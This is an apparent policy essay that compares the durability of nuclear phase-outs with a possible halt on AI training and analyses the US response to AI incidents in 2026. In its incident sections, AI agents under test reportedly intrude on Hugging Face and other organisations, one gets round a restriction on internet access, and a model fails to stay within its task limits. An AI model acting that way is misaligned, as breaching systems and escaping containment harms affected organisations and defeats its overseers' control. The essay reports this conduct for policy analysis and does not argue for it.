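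**Italy** voted in November 1987, eighteen months after Chernobyl, on three questions about how the state chose sites and paid for nuclear plants. None directly proposed a ban, but the government treated the large majorities against nuclear power as a reason to close every plant by 1990. In 2009 Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law to bring nuclear power back. Opponents had already obtained a referendum on that law when the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011. The government suspended its plans and tried to cancel the vote, and Berlusconi said openly that holding it then would have ruled out nuclear power for many years. The vote went ahead in June, with turnout of about 55%, and 94% of voters rejected his plans. In 2025 Giorgia Meloni's cabinet approved another bill to allow new reactors.

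**Germany** took longer to act. Chernobyl persuaded the Social Democrats to oppose nuclear power, but they were not in government, and the governing parties kept the existing plants running. The Social Democrats and the Greens won power in 1998, and in 2002 Germany passed a law that banned new plants and limited the lives of existing ones. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended those lives by an average of twelve years. Within days of Fukushima she closed the oldest reactors for three months. Two weeks later the Greens won enough seats in Baden-Württemberg's state election to lead the state government, and in June the federal parliament voted to close all the remaining plants by the end of 2022. A gas shortage after Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last closures until April 2023. An ARD poll that month found that 59% of Germans thought the closures were wrong, but the government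 went ahead with them.

Japan's nuclear reactors shut down after Fukushima even though the country never passed a ban. Operators stopped each reactor for its routine inspection and could not get approval to restart it. Two reactors ran from July 2012 to September 2013, and then none ran until August 2015. Tens of thousands of people protested outside the prime minister's office in the summer of 2012, but that December voters gave a landslide to the Liberal Democrats, the large party most favourable to nuclear power. Most reactors still stayed shut, because a new regulator had set stricter standards, local leaders could withhold their consent and judges sometimes ordered reactors to stop. By the end of 2025, 14 of the 33 usable reactors had restarted.

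### What made a halt last

The table sets out the conditions that people most often credit for a lasting halt.

| | Replacement for the lost electricity | Party behind the halt | Reactors closed for good | How long the halt held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Poor for existing reactors, but new ones were hardly needed | Centre Party, until 2005 | Two by 2005 | Ban on new reactors, 30 years; closure timetable, 3 years |
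| Italy | Easy, since nuclear supplied under 5% | No large party throughout | All | 22 years, then renewed by voters in 2011 |
| Germany | Costly | Greens and Social Democrats | All | Weakened after 8 years, restored in 2011, complete in 2023 |
| Japan | Costly imported fuel | None in government after 2012 | 21 of 54 | Almost complete for 4 years, partial since |

A cheap replacement for nuclear power helped Italy's restrictions last, and Sweden dropped its timetable for closing reactors because it lacked one. But Germany and Japan lived with expensive replacements for years, so restrictions can last without a cheap one. Under a halt on AI training, people would keep the models they already use. That would help the halt's supporters, but less so as people came to expect medical or economic gains from the next model.

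An organised party mattered most in Germany, where the phase-out law passed only once the Greens were in government. The Social Democrats had called in 1986 for a phase-out within ten years, and that deadline was long past by then. In Sweden, the ban lasted only four more years after the Centre Party, which had led the opposition to nuclear power since 1973, allied with three parties that favoured nuclear power ahead of the 2006 election. But halts in Italy and Japan lasted without such a party because someone else could block a restart. Forecasters should therefore look for any group that can block a reversal, including courts, regulators and local governments. No American party had adopted a halt on AI training as its cause, as the Greens had done with nuclear closure.

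The difficulty of undoing a closure is the explanation that fits the cases best. No reactor in the four countries has returned to service after its owner began to dismantle it. When Berlusconi wanted nuclear power back, he had to plan new plants that would have taken a decade to build, long enough for another accident to happen first. Japan's owners kept many reactors intact and spent heavily on upgrades so that they could restart them, and the reactors that returned to service came from this group.

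A halt on AI training would be much more like Japan's. The chips would stay in their data centres, earning money by running existing models, and the half-trained model would be saved as files, so a company could resume within days. Restarting might become cheaper during the halt as chips and methods improved. Supporters who want a halt to last would need to make restarting harder or more expensive, for example by requiring companies to apply for a licence or by moving the chips to other uses under long contracts.

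Opponents of a shutdown can also make it more expensive. Germany agreed in 2021 to pay its power companies about €2.4 billion for closing nuclear plants early. In October 2025 the Swedish government appointed an investigator to propose how the state should compensate reactor owners if future politicians order another phase-out, and the World Nuclear Association reports that the interim proposals included a right to compensation for unfinished reactors. AI developers could ask for similar promises in exchange for building data centres, and a later legislature would then have to compensate them for a halt.

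A new accident also revived two of the halts. Bergenäs found in 2009 that all the other countries with phase-out policies, including Italy and Germany, had reversed them or partly backed away. Fukushima led both countries to restore the policy, but Sweden, whose parliament had voted for replacement reactors nine months earlier, did not reverse that decision. The accident seems to have mattered most where opponents already had a vote scheduled or a strong party ready to benefit. Anyone forecasting that an AI halt will last a decade should state whether the forecast assumes another serious incident in that time.

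### Ranking restrictions by the attention they need

The ranking below starts with the restriction that needs the most continuing public attention to stay in force for two years.

| Restriction | Who can end it | When it needs public attention after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Company pause | A few executives | Almost all the time |
| One-year moratorium | Nobody has to, since it expires | At each renewal |
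| Executive order | The president | When the president or a successor wants to drop it |
| Statute with an agency | Congress, or officials who weaken it | Seldom, if organised groups watch the agency |

A company pause comes first because the company loses money every week while its competitors may not. The public also has to take the company's word for what it has stopped, and the company usually decides when it has met its own conditions for restarting, as with the pauses of 2026. The pause could still outlast the headlines if executives are afraid of being sued or of what the next model might do. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until government guidelines replaced it in 1976. But they were a small community with few products to sell, unlike AI developers now.

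A statutory moratorium is among the restrictions most likely to survive the first year, because repealing it early would take a new law. It ranks second because lasting two years would require a renewal, and by then most of the original alarm will have gone. Majority support may not be enough to renew it. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban expired in September 2004 although polls found that about two-thirds of Americans wanted to keep it.

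A better-designed moratorium can last a long time. In 1981 Congress began banning new oil leases off parts of the American coast, and later off most of it, by adding a one-year ban to the Interior Department's spending bill. It renewed the ban every year until 2008, when petrol prices were at record highs. Congress had to pass a spending measure each year, and legislators from coastal states made sure it included the ban. Supporters of an AI moratorium would need a similar annual bill and a group of legislators whose voters consistently cared about AI training. Legislators from districts with data centres might care, but many would oppose restrictions.

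An executive order can last many years if later presidents don't object to it. The first President Bush restricted offshore drilling in 1990, President Clinton extended the restriction, and it stood for 18 years until the second President Bush removed it in July 2008. Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months because the next president objected to it. To last two years, an order needs little public attention if a president who believes in it issues it early in the term, but a great deal if it comes in the last year before an election that the other party might win. A president who issued an order only to calm an outcry could drop it as soon as the outcry ended.

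A statute with an agency needs the most public attention to pass but the least to survive. Once it has passed, the main danger is the gradual weakening that Coffee described. Preventing this depends on people who keep following the subject after the public loses interest, such as advocacy groups with their own engineers, a committee chair or a company that has already paid to comply. A forecaster can check each year whether the agency's budget has kept up with inflation, how many of the required rules are final, whether the threshold still covers the most capable models and whether anyone has paid a penalty. The forecaster could reasonably predict, for instance, an 85% chance that the law still exists in five years but only a 40% chance that it still stops the training runs it was written to stop.

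## Applying the method to the AI incidents of 2026

Between July and December 2026 the United States had repeated AI incidents, a burst of public alarm, several drafted bills and a national election. The theories predict policy change in roughly these conditions. Yet by 1 December Congress had passed no limit on AI training. Companies had paused some of their own work, voters had restricted data centres in dozens of places, and legislators had turned to exports of computer chips.

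### From the first intrusion to the White House accord

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

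On 30 July Anthropic said that its Claude models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The company disclosed a fourth incident in early September. By mid-October, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies whose agents had intruded on other organisations' systems.

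Widespread alarm began only on 8 September, nearly eight weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, set it off. He warned in the *Wall Street Journal* and on CNN that AI could kill everyone. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* describes the days that followed. Parents at a school hockey match asked a New Jersey congressman what was going on, and people at a Bible study asked a Miami pastor about AI. Daniel Roher, whose March documentary on AI risk had made less impact than he hoped, began to get calls from worried friends and relatives.

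*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out in the same week. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to moderate its pace. Two days later President Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

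On 29 September Trump met the heads of several AI companies at the White House. He said afterwards that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It was voluntary and unenforceable in court, and it did not limit training.

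### How long the company pauses lasted

The companies' own pauses were the only restrictions on development that resulted directly from the incidents. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September announcement.

| Company and date of announcement | What stopped | How long |
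|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned run of the same kind of training | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, by 25 September | All other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | No end date, only a condition |

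OpenAI restarted its largest run eleven days before Coxon's warning, so public alarm can't have caused or prolonged the August pauses. The September pause came during the alarm, but the Press Trust of India linked it to a new incident on 20 September, when an agent got round a restriction on its internet access. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. On either account, the companies seem to have responded mainly to what they had found in their own systems.

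This is a partial exception to the earlier claim that a company pause needs public attention almost all the time. A short pause to repair a fault evidently needs very little attention. But these pauses covered only particular kinds of work, and all but the last ended within weeks. OpenAI said it would resume the remaining work once it was confident in additional safeguards.

Reuters also reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks in internal tests. Withholding a finished model does not stop a company from training the next one, though it may be a sensible precaution.

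### The incidents on the focusing-event checklist

The Hugging Face intrusion and the later disclosures give different answers to several of the eight questions.

| Question | Hugging Face intrusion | Later disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Did the public expect it? | No | More so each time |
| What was new? | Hundreds of agents acting together | More companies, and government systems |
| What harm could a non-specialist see? | Very little | Very little |
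| Which place or group suffered? | A company and the developers who use it | Scattered organisations |
| When did people find out? | Within days | In some cases, after months |
| Were groups ready, and did the industry talk? | Yes, on both sides | Yes, on both sides |
| What did people blame? | Poor isolation, or the training of such agents | The same |
| Was it over? | Yes, within days | No, disclosures continued into October |

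The answers to the two most important questions point in opposite directions. The incidents gave organised advocates a specific example to use. In mid-September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that incidents involving "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any remaining doubt about what such agents could do. But the incidents produced no pictures and no obvious victims, and the companies were quick to discuss them. That combination resembles Three Mile Island more than the *Exxon Valdez*.

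The later disclosures did worse on timing. Anthropic's first three breaches became public up to three months after they happened, and the access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was also disclosed months later. The timing part of Birkland's test is about whether officials and the public learn of an event together. The Medicare incident could therefore still qualify if Australian officials found out at about the same time as everyone else, but not if they had known for months.

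The delay also means that a forecaster explaining changes in public attention has to count incidents by the date they were disclosed, not the date they happened. The known incidents began in April, but their disclosures ran from July to October.

In July, the checklist would have led a forecaster to expect strong interest among specialists and officials and a weak public response. That was right for about eight weeks. Then Coxon, an insider, resigned and alarmed the public, and the checklist has no question about insiders. The resignation harmed nobody and revealed no new incident, so it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense. It was closer to Kingdon's idea of a symbol that catches on.

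The incidents may still have prepared the audience for Coxon. Nate Soares, who has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, said that the message "never broke containment until now". Roher's film had carried much the same message in March, before the intrusions, and had a mixed reception. A software executive told the *Journal*, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, that the Anthropic employees' posts and the Hugging Face intrusion had together changed how his customers thought about security. Without the intrusions, Coxon might have drawn no more attention than other worried researchers. Alternatively, the intrusions may hardly have mattered, and a man leaving a well-paid job may have made better television than a filmmaker did.

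### Opinion, which hardly moved

Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026 on the pace of AI, with their wording. They are easy to misread as a trend.

| Poll and dates | Sample and margin of error | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, ±3 points | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
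| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 points | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | Should companies stop or slow development of powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% faster |
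| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 points | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters, ±3.4 points | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

Support for slowing or stopping was 22 points higher in the Quinnipiac poll than in the CBS poll little over a week earlier, but the difference in wording explains this much better than a change in opinion. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and offered a halt with a stated reason and an end point, and 30% chose to stop. CBS offered a plain stop, and only 12% chose it. The results are somewhat encouraging for supporters of a restriction that lapses once someone has evaluated the systems, but much less so for supporters of an indefinite halt.

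The best comparison over time comes from a single pollster, Economist/YouGov. The share of its respondents who said AI was moving too fast was 71% in May, before any of the disclosures, and 71% again in October, after most of them. The May sample may not have matched October's registered voters exactly, and neither poll measured how strongly people felt. Still, the figure should have risen if the incidents and the September alarm had turned many people against fast development, although there were fewer people left to persuade because a large majority already held that view.

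Party differences were moderate. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast". At least half of Republicans took the cautious side on three of the four questions with party figures. The exception was the CBS question, on which 41% did. The Los Angeles Times reported that AP-NORC also found about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

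By October the public associated AI with hacking more than with extinction. In the ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% a high risk to many jobs and 33% a high risk of human extinction. The intrusions may partly explain the hacking figure, though the poll has no earlier figure to compare it with. If they do, most people may have concluded that AI companies need better security, which is a much easier demand to meet than a halt on training.

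### Salience, which stayed low

In September a group founded by Alex Bores, who had lost a race for Congress after the AI industry campaigned against him, commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. The fieldwork took place in the same month as the alarm. Half of the voters said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last among the 13 issues they were asked about (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The result is more believable because Bores had good reason to want AI to rank highly.

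Answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem show the same thing, since technology had risen only to 1% by September. By comparison, GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans named terrorism in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A Ukrainian summary of Gallup's poll of 4–19 November, UA.News' *Задоволеність ситуацією у США впала до 18%*, reports that 20% named the cost of living, 16% the economy in general and 3% fuel prices. It gives no figure for AI, so the series here ends in September.

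Other news competed for attention throughout. The United States was at war with Iran. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that the share of Americans who were very concerned about petrol and energy prices rose from 43% in January to 74% by early October. In the same survey, of 5,062 adults between 28 September and 4 October, half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Slightly fewer, 48%, were very concerned about people being unable to find jobs, but far more were very concerned about food, healthcare and housing costs. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) apparently comes from the same October poll in which 71% said AI was advancing too quickly.

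The evidence from searches is thin. Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by over 5,000% from August to September, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?*. The article doesn't give the totals, so the rise could have been from 100 searches to about 5,100. It is based on a report by a learning app, which has a commercial interest in people wanting to learn survival skills. The figure is decent evidence of a burst of interest in September, but estimating the half-life of that interest requires weekly data.

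The evidence on news coverage is mostly anecdotes from that same week. One person in the Miami pastor's congregation said the subject had been "an isolated thing" but was now "everywhere in the press". A forecaster could measure coverage over time by counting AI stories in a fixed list of newspapers, but would have to exclude the many about data centres, share prices and, from late October, the chip maker Nvidia.

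### A window that closed in eight days

Congress had proposals ready in September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes the main ones:

- Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and assess the risk of incidents, including loss of control.
- The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make large developers publish safety frameworks, and would override state laws on AI development for three years.
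- A bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

None of these bills would have halted training. Lieu and Moran's went furthest, because it would have let officials stop models. Hawley described his bill as putting "a little more process" around testing that the administration was already doing informally. The FRONTIER Act could have left developers with fewer obligations in states that had passed stricter laws, so a forecaster who counted it only as a restriction would have been partly wrong.

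On 16 September, eight days after Coxon's warning, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterm elections. The House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the vote. Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. Senator John Kennedy, who had his own bill for a company-controlled kill switch, thought Congress could not pass an AI bill before the election and probably could not in the session after it either.

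The legislative calendar, disagreement over which bill to support, and opposition from the Speaker and the president ended the chance to pass a bill before public interest had much time to fade. The accord two weeks later let opponents of legislation also argue that the companies had already agreed to police themselves. Johnson had made that case on 15 September, when he announced that he and Trump were summoning the companies' leaders.

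State laws were further along, but the incidents didn't cause them. California passed SB 53 in 2025. According to the legal news service Mondaq, New York had completed its RAISE Act by April 2026, a safety law for the most capable models that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The election and the ballot measures

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They would probably still need Republican support to restrict AI training. At least four Republican senators would have to agree before most bills could come to a vote, and overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators, eleven more than the Democrats have.

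*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* describes the same question as covering "AI and data centers" together. The difference matters because, if Engadget's description is right, voters worried about rogue agents and voters worried about water bills would have given the same answer. CBS News found a similar result, but it may not be independent, because American networks have often shared exit-poll interviews.

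Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which rejected a requirement for public hearings on large projects. Ohio had about half of the measures. Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres outright, with 76% and 77% in favour. These were all local votes, although some headlines gave the impression of statewide bans. Many of the measures are narrow, and the most common type caps a project's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts.

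The measures differ in how long they last without further action. One in Maine stops data centres for 180 days and will lapse in about May 2027 unless renewed. One in Kansas bans facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day for ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

None of these limits restricts AI training itself. A company that can't build a data centre in Ohio can build one elsewhere, or train in the ones it already has. National Law Review reports early signs that the limits are making existing facilities more valuable, because they face less new competition. Their owners may come to defend the limits that benefit them, much as Lloyd Blankfein's bank, Goldman Sachs, benefited from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

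### November's turn to chip exports

On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of a major Nvidia customer, who had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump lobbied it directly.

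Lau and colleagues report that officials and legislators then moved quickly. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, and a week later it restricted trade with the customer and six other companies. Members of both parties worked to add export controls to the annual defence bill, with support from Johnson, who had opposed action on AI safety in September, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. The bill had not passed by 1 December.

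The Commerce Department had probably been working on its rule before the scandal, since agencies seldom write one in 18 days. Even so, Congress responded far more readily to the scandal than to five months of AI incidents. The scandal had one central person to blame and involved a foreign adversary. The bills already existed and could be added to the annual defence bill. Most importantly, the remedy fitted the image of AI as a race with China, which a limit on American training would have challenged.

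Export controls may slow training in China, but they don't restrict American developers. They also compete with safety bills for lawmakers' time. House Democrats and outside groups listed surveillance, the Nvidia affair and companies' disclosure of safety incidents on their oversight agenda for 2027, and committees will have to decide which comes first.

Work on the safety bills continued. A new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House attracted more than two dozen members and plans to advise Congress whenever an AI system malfunctions. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte, so that it would override only weaker state laws and would require audits when AI systems help to build new ones. In October, Jeffries declined to rule out a special committee on AI, but by November some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own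 authority. Baumgartner and Jones describe this kind of dispute over who handles an issue. A new committee would probably give the companies' critics a better hearing, while dividing the subject among the old committees would protect existing arrangements.

### What the theories would have predicted

Anyone who makes this comparison in December knows the outcome, so the predictions below are ones that follow fairly directly from each theory.

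| Theory | What it implied | What had happened by 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | Alarm, together with confidence in a solution, and later a slow loss of interest as the cost became clear | Alarm in September, little confidence in either party, and arguments about cost from the first week |
| Focusing events | Hearings and rival interpretations after an incident without visible harm, but few laws | Letters, new caucuses and promises of oversight, but no law |
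| Policy windows | Change where a ready proposal met a deadline and willing politicians | Safety bills missed the session before the election, and chip bills got into talks on the defence bill |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Usually almost no change, with an occasional jump, often in a new place | No federal limit on training, but a sudden rise in local limits on data centres |

All four theories look fairly good, but mostly because they predicted that Congress would do little. Someone who knew only that Congress rarely passes a major law within five months would have predicted the same. The comparison is therefore most useful for predictions that could easily have been wrong.

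Downs's account was least accurate in predicting that confidence would accompany alarm. About 4 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. The costs also entered the debate much earlier than his sequence predicts. Trump and Johnson cited competition with China within a week of Coxon's warning, while most people were still learning about the problem.

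Birkland's work predicted the weak public response in July and August, but not the strong one in September. Repetition could explain the September response, since several disclosures close together look like a trend, as Kingdon suggested of air crashes. But with only one case, we can't separate the effect of repetition from that of Coxon's warning.

Kingdon's account fits the incidents best. It explains why the September bills failed although people were alarmed, and why the chip bills advanced although most voters had probably never thought about export licences. The chip episode will be stronger evidence for his account if the defence bill passes with the controls in it. If negotiators drop them, the match between problem, proposal and deadline will not have been enough to get the controls passed.

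Five months is too short to settle several other questions. By 1 December, twelve weeks had passed since Coxon's warning. In the invented example of decay, polls could not tell a fast fade from a slow one until about week 24. For the September alarm, that would be late February 2027, and polls would show the difference by then only if pollsters asked the same question often enough. The new Congress would not meet until January, so the election had not yet affected legislation. The companies' accord was two months old, too new for anyone to have tested whether its signatories keep to it under commercial pressure.

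It is also unclear what would have happened without an election. The campaign hurt the safety bills by taking legislators away from Washington when they were most worried, but it also gave candidates a reason to talk about AI for weeks after the September alarm might otherwise have faded. There is no comparable year from which to judge which effect was larger.

### Whether data centres and jobs kept AI on the agenda

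Opposition to data centres was well established before the September alarm. Democrats had coalesced around the issue about a year before the election, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, and Gallup had found majority concern about local construction by May. In August, after the first intrusions had become public, 65% of 1,000 adults surveyed said they would oppose a data centre in their community. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that, when asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry.

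The same survey found that opponents of data centres favoured the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%, and that the link remained after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. That is consistent with opposition to data centres winning votes for Democrats, but people who already disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he praised them. There is some evidence from Texas that politicians, at least, believed the issue mattered. Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make the state the centre of AI development, then said it would stop issuing permits for data centres. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the halt was "in name only", promised a moratorium and won. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations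 ahead* (2026).

Some of this opposition may be about AI itself. In the CBS exit poll, the people who thought AI did more harm than good, who were most of the electorate, were also the ones who opposed a local data centre. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, said data centres represented voters' worries about losing their jobs to AI as well as about their energy bills. A data centre is one of the few parts of the industry that a voter can see and vote against. But Steinhauser's group benefits from that interpretation, and most of the objections people gave in their own words were local.

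Fear for jobs had also been growing for years. In August 2026, 27% of workers told Gallup that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 13% in 2017, according to dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* (2026). Gallup interviewed them from 3 to 24 August, so the September alarm did not contribute to the increase. Worry about layoffs, shorter hours and lower wages stayed about the same over the past year, which suggests that workers were worried about technology in particular and not just a weak economy. The fear was more common among workers under 45 (34%) than among older workers (19%). Unemployment was only 4.1%, so workers still mostly feared something that had not happened to them.

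The incidents and the resignation put AI safety on the governmental agenda in September, when Hawley and Blumenthal cited the intrusions and legislators of both parties promoted their bills, but they hardly registered on the public agenda as Gallup measures it. Data centres did far more to make AI an election issue, and they led to the only new restrictions that voters themselves approved. Without the incidents, AI would probably still have been a campaign issue in Ohio and Texas, but Congress would have had much less reason to discuss rogue agents.

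Data centres will keep returning to the ballot, with votes due in Arkansas on 1 December and North Dakota on 15 December. AP-NORC's respondents wanted the government to protect workers about as much as they wanted it to keep AI under human control, so widespread job losses could also keep AI on the agenda.

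## Forecasting how long pressure could hold a halt on AI development

The United States had not halted AI training by December 2026, so any forecast of how long a halt would last has to state its assumptions about what kind of incident happens first, how attention fades afterwards and when the halt comes up for renewal. The forecasts below concern a mandatory American halt on training models above a certain size. The halt would lapse after six months unless renewed. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether an incident would lead to such a halt.

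### What writers expect of a warning shot

Before July 2026, some AI security experts thought only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would create enough public pressure to make policymakers act, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), by Holly Elmore, who founded the pro-halt campaign group PauseAI US, had already warned campaigners against counting on such a disaster. Elmore expects most AI disasters to cause confusion. In her imagined example, an AI system that runs life-support machines kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, a family suspects murder, and much of the public has moved on by the time investigators find the cause. She thinks an incident works as a warning only if people quickly see that it confirms a danger they already understood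 and know what to do next. The more work campaigners had done beforehand, the more they would therefore gain from a disaster.

Stefan Torges replied that political scientists have found reasonable support for the idea that shocks change policy, and that the launch of ChatGPT set off a burst of policymaking, though little of it lasted. He agreed that using a shock takes a lot of groundwork. The alarm of September 2026 is harder for Elmore to explain, because it reached school hockey matches and Bible studies, where campaigners had presumably done little. Congress then passed nothing, as she would have expected. But her claim is difficult to test, since anyone can say after a failure that there was too little groundwork. Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes is better evidence for her claim than any AI incident so far.

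In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares doubted that even good groundwork would be enough. After COVID-19, advocates had failed to get a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Few people profit from that research, while AI has enormous commercial backing, so Soares expected governments to do worse with AI. Readers objected that this was only one case and that a government can succeed at a hard problem after failing at an easier one, and suggested the slow spread of nuclear weapons as an example. Others answered that the superpowers had their own reasons to stop that spread, and that bans tend to succeed when there is little demand for what they prohibit.

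That last point counts heavily against a halt on AI training, but Soares's own case has become less bleak. The American government had already stopped funding some gain-of-function research from October 2014 to December 2017, after accidents at federal laboratories, and President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025. A halt on research can last three years, at least when it covers only publicly funded scientists and costs companies little.

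Accidents have seldom led to international agreements. Chernobyl is the main exception. Within five months governments adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on providing help after an accident. Fallout had crossed borders, and the Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had the staff to draft a treaty. Neither convention required anyone to close a reactor. Fukushima, which received the same top severity rating, led to a non-binding action plan. Countries took more than five years after the first COVID-19 cases to adopt a pandemic treaty, and the United States stayed out.

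A country can halt training without a treaty, which is the best reason not to read too much into this record. But if there is still no treaty when the halt comes up for renewal, opponents will say that Chinese developers have had six months to catch up.

The argument that preparation helps groups use a brief period of public attention is stronger for ordinary legislation than for a halt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047, warned that policy windows "do not remain open indefinitely". Newsom signed SB 53 about three months after the report, but that law does not restrict which models developers can train. Groups tend to prepare proposals they think can pass, so more preparation may produce more laws like SB 53 without making a halt more likely.

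Restrictions prepared in a hurry can also have gaps. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill was still in committee four months later. Its incident rules cover only systems that a company offers to others and exclude incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the rules apparently would not have covered it.

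Oliver Guest, in a post for the research group Rethink Priorities, gave three reasons why even thoroughly alarmed governments might fail to act. They may be unable to put measures in place quickly. They may decide that the benefits of advanced AI are worth the risk, since whatever convinces them that AI is powerful will also make it look useful. And countries may not trust each other to keep an agreement. He also thought the time to act might be short even if public attention lasted, because a system able to cause a disaster may be only slightly less capable than one able to cause an existential catastrophe.

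The case against using past disasters as a guide is that AI systems become more capable between one incident and the next, whereas an oil spill does not make the next one larger. A sufficiently capable system might kill everybody. Leaders who believed this would be afraid for their own lives and might act without waiting for voters to demand it.

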